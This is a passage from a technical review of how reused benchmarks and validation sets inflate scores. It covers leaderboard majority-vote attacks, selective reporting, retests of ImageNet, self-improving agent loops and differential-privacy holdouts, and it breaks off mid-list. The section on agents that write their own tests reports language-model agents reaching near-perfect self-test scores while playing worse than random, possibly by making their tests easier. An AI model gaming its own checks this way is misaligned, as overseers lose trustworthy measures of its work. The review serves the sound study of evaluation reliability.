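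### Learning from random guesses

Adaptive reuse can inflate a score much more. Suppose someone sets the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. No classifier can do better than 50 percent on new questions of this kind, so any excess over 50 percent on the test is error. An analyst submits 100 random sets of answers and sees only the total score for each.

The standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.58 percentage points. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so selecting the best of the 100 submissions gives a score of about $50 + 2.51 \times 1.58 = 54$ percent.

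The analyst can inflate the score further by using all 100 results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that takes a majority vote among the submissions scoring at least half. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also includes the submissions scoring below half, but reverses their answers, since reversing a set that is right 48 percent of the time makes it right 52 percent of the time. The analyst then answers each question by a majority vote of all 100 sets.

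After the reversals, every submission scores at least 50 percent. If $X$ is the score of a random submission, the average score after reversal is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + E\left|X - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} = 0.5126,$$

because a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from its mean. So each of the 100 votes on a given question is right with probability 0.5126, and the votes are independent of one another. The number of correct votes has a mean of 51.26 and a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is right with probability

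$$\Phi\left(\frac{51.26 - 50}{5}\right) = \Phi(0.252) \approx 0.60,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. For $k$ submissions and $n$ questions the general formula is $\Phi\left(\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}\right)$. The same calculations for other numbers of submissions give these expected scores on the 1,000 questions:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote after reversals | Accuracy on new questions |
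|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

The score also rose in Zheng's simulation, from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions on a test of 1,000 labels. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used only 4,000. The attack gained nothing on the other 8,000, where the final answers were still random.

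This requires very little adaptation. The analyst could write all 100 random submissions before seeing any score, and only the final vote depends on the results. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, make the same observation about a related attack. A Bonferroni correction for 101 submissions wouldn't catch it either, because the majority vote easily exceeds the required score of about 55.2 percent.

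Many honest teams combine whichever changes scored well, though few would submit random answers. A team that tries 100 small changes and merges those that raised the score is doing something like Blum and Hardt's version of the attack, which reaches about 57 percent by the same formula. The resemblance is loose because changes to code don't combine the way votes do, and some of them really help.

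### Why adaptive questions cost so much more

We can compare the two effects by asking how fast the error grows with the number of submissions. Start with $k$ classifiers that the analyst fixed before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts the chance that one classifier's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is off by that much is then at most $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If we allow a total failure probability of $\delta$ and solve for the error, we get

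$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. This argument holds however the scores are correlated.

The $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ bound fails for adaptive submissions because the analyst's next classifier depends on the results so far. To cover every case, we would have to count all the classifiers that the analyst might have submitted if earlier results had been different. If each result has only two possible values, there are $2^k$ possible histories after $k$ results, each leading to its own next classifier. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ makes the logarithm proportional to $k$, so the error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

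Feldman and colleagues give $\sqrt{k/n}$ as the worst-case rate when the analyst sees ordinary accuracy scores. The majority vote reaches this rate, scoring about $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$ above chance when $k$ is well below $n$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log k}$ by only 1.4 but $\sqrt{k}$ by 10. A test with 1,000 questions can therefore be used to score a very long list of systems fixed in advance, but a few hundred adaptive submissions may be enough to make its scores meaningless.

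Having more than two possible answers can also slow this down, because a wrong guess doesn't reveal the right answer, and the right answer is less likely to win a vote among many options. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. Their best attack, which started from a good existing model, gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. On 50,000 coin-flip labels, the same number of submissions would gain about 10 points.

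The attack also works on language-model benchmarks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) submitted thousands of random ways of dividing prompts between two models, then used a majority vote to decide which model should answer each prompt. They tried this on data from four benchmarks with two kinds of leaderboard. One published an overall score only when it set a new record. The other published separate scores for each task whenever no earlier submission was at least as good on every task. At the 90th percentile of 250 trials, the gap between scores on reused and held-back data, averaged across the benchmarks, was 4.1 points with the first leaderboard and 8.4 points with the second.

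These are deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same weakness affects ordinary development. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate describes how much a team can overfit if it uses every score as effectively as possible. Most teams don't, and the overfitting that researchers have measured on long-used benchmarks is often much smaller.

### An exaggerated gain from a valid test

Even a correctly used audit set can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a team freezes one candidate and its analysis plan, draws fresh tasks, and runs a one-sided test of the candidate against the incumbent at the 5 percent level. The measured gain is unbiased, and is too high about as often as too low. But if the team reports the gain only when the candidate passes, readers mostly see overestimates.

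The effect is easy to calculate for a candidate with no true gain. Measure the gain in standard errors and call it $Z$. It follows a standard normal distribution, and the candidate passes if $Z$ exceeds 1.645, which happens 5 percent of the time. The average among those that pass is

$$E[Z \mid Z > 1.645] = \frac{1}{0.05}\int_{1.645}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{\varphi(1.645)}{0.05} = \frac{0.103}{0.05} \approx 2.06,$$

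where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. A useless candidate that passes therefore shows an average gain of about two standard errors. In the comparison of versions A and B on 1,000 fresh questions, the standard error was 1.1 points, so this would look like an improvement of about 2.3 points.

Candidates with real gains are also exaggerated, though by less. All the gains in this table are in standard errors:

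| True gain | Chance of passing | Average measured gain if it passes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 26% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 91% | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The test works as designed, passing no more than 5 percent of useless candidates. That guarantee covers the decision to accept a candidate, but not the estimated size of the gain. A team can be right to replace the incumbent and still be wrong by a factor of two about how much better the new version is.

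Larger audit sets help by shrinking the standard error and by making a good candidate less likely to need luck to pass. If a candidate's true gain is 1.1 points, that is one standard error with 1,000 questions, and its measured gain averages about 2.5 points when it passes. With 4,000 questions, the true gain is two standard errors, and the average measured gain when it passes falls to 1.4 points.

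The team could also publish the measured gain for every candidate it audits, including those that fail. Readers could then average the gains across all candidates, which would even out the luck. If the team needs a reliable figure for the candidate it accepted, it can measure that candidate again on new tasks and report the result whatever it is. Reporting the second result only if it looks good would inflate the reported gain again.

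### Correcting the best of a shortlist

New tasks are expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to use the same pool of tasks both to select a candidate and to measure its performance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for teams that search over prompts or small programs built around a fixed language model. SIREN corrects for picking the best of a shortlist, but not for the exaggeration that comes from reporting only candidates that pass a test.

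The search runs first, on its own development questions, and ends with a frozen shortlist of candidates. SIREN then takes a pool of questions that the search never used and splits it at random into two halves. Candidates that score better on one half get more weight. SIREN uses those weights to combine the candidates' scores on the other half into an estimate of performance. Because the weights and the scores they are applied to come from different questions, a candidate's luck on the first half doesn't raise its score on the second. SIREN repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results, so that the estimate depends less on any single split.

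A question can affect the final estimate by changing either the weights or the measured scores. To get a confidence interval without rerunning the search, SIREN calculates the combined effect of each question, then reweights the questions at random 2,000 times and records how much the estimate changes.

The weights vary smoothly with the scores so that the usual large-sample theory still applies when candidates are nearly tied. If the method simply took the top scorer in each split, one question could switch the winner between two such candidates, and the theory would not hold. In a simulation of near ties, intervals based on a strict winner contained the true value 89.8 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 percent.

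That choice also means that SIREN estimates the expected performance of a candidate picked at random according to the weights. In the main experiments those weights are nearly equal, with a candidate at 35 percent accuracy getting only about 5 percent more weight than one at 30 percent. The estimate is close to a plain average over the shortlist, while most teams would deploy the top scorer.

The experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with eleven language models and two search methods. The usual practice, choosing the top scorer and reporting its score on the same questions, gave scores averaging 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value, but that value uses SIREN's weighting. Part of the usual practice's gap is luck, and part may be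 that the top scorer really is better than the shortlist's average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes the two. A team that wants to know how good its chosen candidate is would learn more from scoring it on fresh questions.

SIREN's guarantees also require that the questions in the pool be independent draws from the target population, and that there be enough of them for the large-sample approximations to hold. The shortlist must be fixed, and its candidates must not depend on the pool. A team that resumes its search after reading SIREN's estimate therefore needs a new pool. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

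## How much reused tests have misled in practice

At the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{k/n}$, years of tuning on the same public benchmarks could have made their scores nearly worthless. Researchers can check for this by scoring the same systems on data that nobody has tuned on. The damage was small on long-used image benchmarks and in most of the contests studied. Some automated improvement loops look much worse, but several of the studies that report this measure something other than adaptive reuse.

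### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of labelled photographs like ImageNet, but with only 10 categories. By 2019 researchers had been tuning classifiers on both for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure, with images from the same sources and the same labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, enough to give accuracy a 95 percent confidence interval of about one percentage point either way. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the old and new sets.

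| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 to 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 to 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 to 21 |
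| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. That looks like severe overfitting, but a drop can have other causes. Let $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracy on the populations that the two sets came from. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

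Sampling error on the new set is too small to explain the drop, since with 10,000 images even a 99.99 percent interval extends only two points either way. The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap can't be separated for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop. The best models lost the least. A straight line fits the results well, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (95 percent interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19), so each point gained on the old set came with more than a point on the new one. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, also found smaller drops for newer models.

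The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. Apparently, a small difference in how people filter photographs can lower a classifier's accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years.

This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but weaker evidence that there was no overfitting. Harder images can widen the differences between models. Suppose that, without overfitting, each point gained on the old ImageNet set would have produced a 1.2-point gain on the new one. Overfitting could have removed part of that gain and still left the observed slope of 1.11. Very small leads also disappeared on the new images, such as PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet. A team that used ImageNet to choose between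 models several points apart would usually have chosen correctly, but its ImageNet score would have overstated the accuracy to expect on new photographs by more than ten points.

### Contests with a hidden leaderboard

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, avoids most of the distribution problem. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a typical contest as having a public leaderboard that entrants can see throughout and a private one that stays hidden until the end. If the organisers split the test data between the two at random, both parts come from the same population, so a systematic difference between public and private scores must come from how entrants used the public ones.

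In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private results in over a hundred Kaggle contests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier examined one contest, on predicting the quality of photographs, with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test items. The majority-vote formula predicts that one attacker making that many random submissions against a yes-or-no test of that size would score about 21 points above chance. Yet the 50 best entries by private score did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, which Blum and Hardt attribute to chance differences in difficulty. Ranking entries by private score also favours those that were lucky on the private data, so this comparison could hide a little overfitting.

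One exception is a contest to find traces of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, where the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had been adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The graph of its public score has a sharp peak that the graph of its private score lacks. The top ten teams had similar scores, so the fall of seven places may not reflect a large drop in performance. *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of Kaggle contests for testing AI agents, uses private leaderboards for comparison because its developers found that entries sometimes overfit the public ones.

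### Similar models make similar mistakes

Why did so much reuse do so little harm? One reason is that researchers keep submitting variations on the same few designs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, took 66 ImageNet models and checked, for each of the 2,145 pairs, how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. If two models have error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree in this sense with probability

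$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2).$$

On average this comes to 62 percent for the 66 models. The measured figure was 85 percent.

When models' results tend to agree, chance produces smaller differences between their scores, as it does with candidates from a single team. Agreement of 85 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' results, which reduces the score inflation from picking the best model by a little over a third.

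ImageNet's size matters at least as much as the similarity between models. For models fixed in advance, each with an accuracy of 75.6 percent, the standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that 50,000 images can score 257,397 models, all to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove a version for adaptive submissions, where an analyst can use earlier scores to choose the next model. But it requires similarity among all the models the analyst might have submitted after any possible sequence of scores. Most of those models are never built, so nobody can check this condition directly.

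Mania and colleagues expect several explanations to work together, including that analysts mostly ignore results that don't beat the previous best and that having many answer categories slows an attack on the test.

### Successful strategies have short descriptions

A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the final recipe often consists of a few familiar choices of architecture, optimiser and training schedule. Any information the recipe contains about particular test items must fit into its description, so a recipe with a short description can overfit the test only slightly.

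The bound for $k$ classifiers fixed in advance can be applied to messages. Suppose someone chooses a message $m$ from a finite list $\mathcal{M}$ that was fixed before anyone saw the validation data, and a builder who has never seen that data turns $m$ into a model. The result is one of at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ models, however many scores went into choosing $m$. So $|\mathcal{M}|$ replaces $k$ in the bound, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

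With 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are at most about $10^{165}$ messages. The bound is about six points with 50,000 validation items and about 20 with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, because it counts every string of tokens equally and almost all of them are gibberish.

The stronger evidence comes from their experiments, in which they gave an AI agent, Claude Opus, a training script and told it to improve a model in up to several hundred rounds. The agent could see its validation score but not the validation data. The eight tasks included image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. Another copy of Claude then read the record of the search and summarised the best strategy in 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh copy got only that summary, the training data and some starter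 code, and tried to reproduce the result.

With a 32-token message, the fresh copy matched the original agent at 38 of the 41 points where that agent had set a new best score. With an empty message, it got only as far as the agent's first attempt. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not when compressed to eight.

Matching here means falling no more than 5 percent short, in relative terms. For a classifier with 94 percent accuracy, that allows a shortfall of nearly five points, so substantial overfitting could go unnoticed. Directly comparing the agent's scores on validation and held-back data is more convincing. The two scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks, and for most tasks Bertran and colleagues had created the two sets by randomly splitting a pool of data in half.

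They also reran the search telling the agent only whether each attempt beat its previous best. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are at most $\binom{49}{6}$ ways, about 14 million, to reach the seventh. This gives a bound of 4.7 points on 5,000 items, compared with about 20 points for 50 exact scores. In practice, the extra information made little difference. On all eight tasks, the agent with less feedback did at least as well on held-back data as the agent that saw scores. On the five classification tasks, the validation and held-back scores of the agent with less feedback differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

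To check that agents could overfit, Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score regardless of anything else. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was now more than 10 percent better than the held-back score, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. A 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce the score is therefore a good indicator of gross overfitting. Because the access, the instructions and sometimes the data changed together, the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Training on the validation data is also a cruder fault than adaptive reuse.

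The short-description argument also assumes that the agent had no prior information about the validation data. Most of these datasets are public, and exposure to them through a language model's training data would bypass the 32-token limit.

### Automated loops that gain little on new tasks

Much recent work on self-improving agents changes the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the language model, while leaving the model itself unchanged. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which an agent rewrites its own harness over five rounds. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

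When the researchers let the agent work on all 89 tasks and scored it on the same tasks, the average success rate across three models rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. They then repeated the process with 45 tasks for rewriting the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 held out until the end. On the held-out tasks, the average was 63.2 percent both before and after the rewriting. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4.

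The results don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the method is prone to severe overfitting. A gain of 2.1 points on 89 tasks is about two tasks. On the sealed tasks, each model's score is an average of two runs, or 68 attempts in total, so a change of 1.2 or 1.4 points is about one attempt. The two experiments also used different tasks and separate runs of the method. They show no sign of a gain that carries over to new tasks, but they could easily have missed a true gain of two points, in which case there would have been no overfitting.

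Their other main result is clearer. Giving the original agent five tries at each task, and keeping a try that passed the task's tests, raised the average to 82.0 percent. The evolved harness reached 79.0 percent when its successes over five tries were counted the same way. Much of a harness's apparent improvement can therefore come from having more attempts and a test that picks out a successful one, but users with new problems usually don't have such a test.

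Other work on harnesses reports similar results. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a harness's gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder, and reports that overfitting or extra computation explains a large share in many settings. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or disappeared on new tasks. A larger sealed test set would help measure how much gains shrink. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves its harness on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests it on the other 450. The standard error of a score on 450 tasks is at most 2.4 points, compared with at most 8.6 on 34 tasks.

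### Measurement noise that looks like progress

A system's score can also change even when the system stays the same. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained language model, Qwen3-8B, twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with random word choice switched off. The second run solved six problems the first had failed and failed nine the first had solved. A researcher who thought the model had been trained between the runs would have reported six gains and nine losses.

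Most of this variation comes from how servers group requests. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, the number of changed results fell from 16 to 4. If 15 results change at random in either direction, the total score typically moves by $\sqrt{15}/200$, or about 1.9 points, which is nearly as much as the harness gained on Terminal-Bench. An improvement loop that reruns its tests every round and keeps whatever scores higher can therefore appear to make progress when it has only replaced a system with an identical copy.

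Statistics designed to detect new abilities can be worse. One counts the problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, 7 of 25 competition problems met this standard. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but a single comparison wasn't enough to measure the noise. Across 110 such comparisons, the stricter rule still gave a false-gain rate of 5.8 percent.

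Training also adds randomness. Xu, Yan and colleagues trained the model three times on the answers it gave most often, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A single run could have made the method look like a success or a failure. Larger effects were easy to see. Training on a stronger model's answers raised accuracy on competition problems by 13 to 16 points in all three runs.

In the main comparisons, the training and evaluation problems were separate and evaluation results did not influence training, so none of this is adaptive reuse. The study measures how much apparent improvement a loop can find before it overfits.

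Noise also complicates the results of *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which four AI agents tried to improve another model on six benchmarks by designing its training data. After each attempt, the agent saw a score and other feedback, and at the end it chose one trained model for an official evaluation. Across the 12 settings for which the paper reports the difference, the best score during the search and the official score differed by 3.89 points on average. In one case the score fell from 64 to 52 percent, and in another it rose from 48.3 to 53.3 percent.

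The difference of 3.89 points reflects randomness between runs, plus the luck of picking the highest score, and can't be used to detect adaptive overfitting. The official evaluation used the same tasks, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and only its results stayed hidden from the agents. A model that had overfitted those tasks would therefore do well in both evaluations. On a test of 100 tasks, randomness between runs can give such a difference a standard error of up to seven points, so even the fall of 12 points isn't extraordinary as the largest of a dozen differences.

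Two of Meng and colleagues' headline results also need comparing with what chance alone would produce. In 14 of the 24 settings, a later attempt beat the first. The median search had 4.5 valid attempts, and if every attempt were equally good and there were no ties, a later one would beat the first in roughly three-quarters of searches that long. They also report that of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended on a lower score and five equalled it. None could have ended higher, because its last score would then have been its best.

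Some of the agents' gains are far too large to be noise. For instance, the base model solved 12 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one agent's version solved 46 percent. But each setting had only one run, and because the study had no sealed tasks, it doesn't show how much of such a gain would carry over to new tasks.

### Agents that write their own tests

The worst failures occur when agents control the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues had language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each agent could rewrite both its program and the tests it used to judge that program. The researchers withheld a separate set of games from the agents and used it to test each final program over 30 full episodes.

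All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-test score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but in 15 of them the program played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's five programs all got perfect self-test scores, but its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points. Pu and colleagues cite a study of a different system in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell.

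This result shows that a self-written test can be almost meaningless, which matters for any loop that relies on one. It is weak evidence about how quickly a fixed test becomes unreliable with reuse, because a program could fail the sealed games without having overfitted. The agents could make the tests easier or test the wrong thing from the start, and the sealed games also behaved differently, for example by sometimes repeating the player's last move.

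One part of the experiment comes closer to adaptive reuse. Guo, Cao and colleagues ran two versions of their outside check on hidden games. In one, the agent received only the decision to accept or reject the candidate, and in the other it also received the scores from the check. On Breakout, where players earn points by breaking bricks, hiding the scores led to better final programs for five of six models and a tie for the other. The largest difference was 35.1 points with the scores hidden against 12.7 with them shown. But each average covers only three runs, and the spreads overlap for all six models, so the result suggests but does not establish that showing the scores does harm.

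The outside check may also get too much credit. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of candidates, unprotected agents averaged 7.7 points on Breakout and agents with the outside check averaged 15.4. Agents that used only their own tests, but went back to the incumbent when a candidate failed those tests, averaged 13.9. Most of the benefit in that comparison therefore came from keeping a good program. The check also made errors. In one run it accepted a candidate whose score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 on the check but fell from 17.6 to 13.8 on the sealed games.

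### Why some loops do worse than ImageNet

These comparisons differ in so many ways that their gaps can't go on one scale.

| Study | Size of the reused test | Rounds of feedback | Reported gap | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, ImageNet | 50,000 images | About a decade of papers | 11 to 14 points | Harder new images |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | 5,000 to 50,000 items | Up to 50 | 0.0 to 1.9 points | Sampling error, picking the best |
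| Wang and colleagues | 89 tasks | 5 | About 2 points | Different tasks, separate runs, noise |
| Meng and colleagues | Up to 100 tasks | 2 to 15 attempts | 3.9 points, in both directions | Noise and picking the best, since the tasks were the same |
| Guo, Cao and colleagues | Tests written by the agent | 10 | No common scale | Easier tests, changed games |
| Xu, Yan and colleagues | 200 problems | None | 15 changed results | Nothing but noise |

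The experiment by Bertran and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of reuse, because it scores the same model on two random halves of one pool of data. Kaggle contests have the same advantage when their test data is split at random.

The number of rounds is a poor guide to how much a reused test misleads. ImageNet went through many more rounds than any of the agent experiments, and its rankings held up. Test size fits these results better. For a model with 75 percent accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points on 50,000 images and 4.6 points on 89 tasks. Improvements of one or two points are therefore detectable on ImageNet, but a loop that selects for them on 89 tasks will mostly pick versions that scored well by luck. The 39-point gap in CoEvoBench, the largest with a proper split, also came from a small set.

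It is less clear how much the similarity between candidates protects these loops. Candidates built around the same language model probably succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, which reduces the role of luck in choosing between them. But they may also be nearly equal in true performance, and then more of the choices depend on luck.

Richer feedback makes more overfitting possible, but builders don't always use what they see. Bertran and colleagues' agents saw exact scores for hundreds of rounds and hardly overfitted. Overfitting probably also depends on what builders can store in the thing they build. A recipe for training an image classifier has little room for facts about individual test images, while a harness can contain pages of instructions and notes, some of which may apply only to a single task that the agent has read. The short-description argument would then imply more overfitting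 in harnesses than in training recipes, and more in long harnesses than in short ones. None of these studies tests this.

They also leave out the control group needed to separate adaptive reuse from picking the best of many. Researchers could have one group of agents build candidates with feedback from the test and another build the same number without it, then run the highest scorer from each group on sealed tasks. Picking the best of many would inflate both winners' test scores, so any extra inflation in the group with feedback would come from adaptation. Repeating each search several times and rerunning an unchanged system would show how much of the difference was noise.

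## Reusing a holdout by limiting what it reveals

It is hard to tell afterwards how much reuse has inflated a score. A team can instead decide in advance how much its test may reveal, which limits how far reuse can inflate later scores. It can keep the test's answers to the team's queries short, so that they carry few bits about the test items, or add random noise, so that no single item has much effect on any answer.

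Research on these methods calls the reused data a holdout, although it is a validation set because its results guide development. The methods aim to keep scores on it close to population performance despite this reuse.

### Counting the possible answers

The counting argument for short strategy descriptions also applies to a holdout's answers. If builders can receive at most $N$ different sequences of answers, and any system fixed in advance has at most a $\beta$ chance of getting a misleading score, then the system they build has at most an $N\beta$ chance. This is the description-length bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Each extra bit in the answers doubles $N$ and therefore the bound.

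With 10,000 test items, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that a fixed system's score is off by more than three percentage points at no more than $2e^{-18}$, or about 3 in 100 million. After the holdout has returned 10 bits of answers, the bound rises to about 3 in 100,000. After 20 bits it is about 3 percent, and after 25 bits it exceeds 100 percent.

Twenty bits can cover a long run of answers if nearly all of them are the same. The same paper describes SparseValidate, a method that tells builders only whether each candidate failed a check and stops answering after a set number of failures. If the limit is three, builders who have received 1,000 answers and can still ask another question have seen at most two failures. There are only 500,501 possible sequences of answers with so few failures, or about 19 bits, so the chance of a misleading score for the next system is at most 1.5 percent.

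### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Let $A$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets that differ in a single item. $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$P[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(S') \in O] + \delta.$$

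When $\varepsilon$ is small, each output is almost equally likely for either dataset. The term $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions and is often zero.

The usual way to meet this standard is to add noise to the reported score. Replacing one item in a holdout of 10,000 changes a system's score by at most 1/10,000 before noise is added. If the holdout's owner draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak, and the noise averages one percentage point in size, then $\varepsilon = 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$, and replacing an item changes the probability of any reported score by a factor of at most about 1.01.

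Two properties make the definition useful for adaptive testing. First, anything computed from a private answer, without looking at the data again, is just as private. This covers whatever builders do with a reported score, including designing the next system. Second, privacy declines predictably as answers accumulate. A hundred answers, each with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1, or about 0.54 if we allow a $\delta$ of one in a million. With that allowance, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

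Differential privacy prevents overfitting by ensuring that the system that builders make can hardly depend on any one holdout item. If a system did unusually well on an item because that item was in the holdout, replacing the item would probably have led the builders to make a different system. Differential privacy rules this out, so the system should do about as well on items in the holdout as on items outside it.

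We can put this argument in symbols. Let $A(S)$ be the next system, $Z_i$ an item in the holdout $S$, and $S'$ the same holdout with a new item in place of $Z_i$. For scores between 0 and 1, and with $\delta = 0$,

$$E[s(A(S), Z_i)] \le e^{\varepsilon} E[s(A(S'), Z_i)] = e^{\varepsilon} E[\mu(A(S))].$$

The inequality follows from the definition of privacy. The equality holds because $S'$ doesn't contain $Z_i$, so $Z_i$ is a new item for the system $A(S')$, and because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. If the total $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the system is right 80 percent of the time, its expected holdout score is at most 0.8 points too high.

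This shows only that scores are nearly right on average. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that they are also close to population performance with high probability. For a given accuracy, adding independent noise to every score lets a holdout of $n$ items answer up to about $n^2$ adaptive questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Exact scores can fail after about $n$ questions, as they do for the majority vote of random classifiers.

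The exponent is two because the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of answers. Each noisy score has an $\varepsilon$ of $1/(\sigma n)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and the total after $k$ answers is about $\sqrt{k}/(\sigma n)$. For fixed $\sigma$, this total stays small until $k$ approaches $n^2$.

### Thresholdout

Noise on every answer is wasteful if most of the answers would have told the builders nothing new. Thresholdout, the main method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, uses the training data to avoid this. Builders may study the training set freely, but can reach the holdout only by submitting questions, such as "how accurate is this system?" For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

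1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, after adding fresh noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is within the noisy threshold, it returns the training value.
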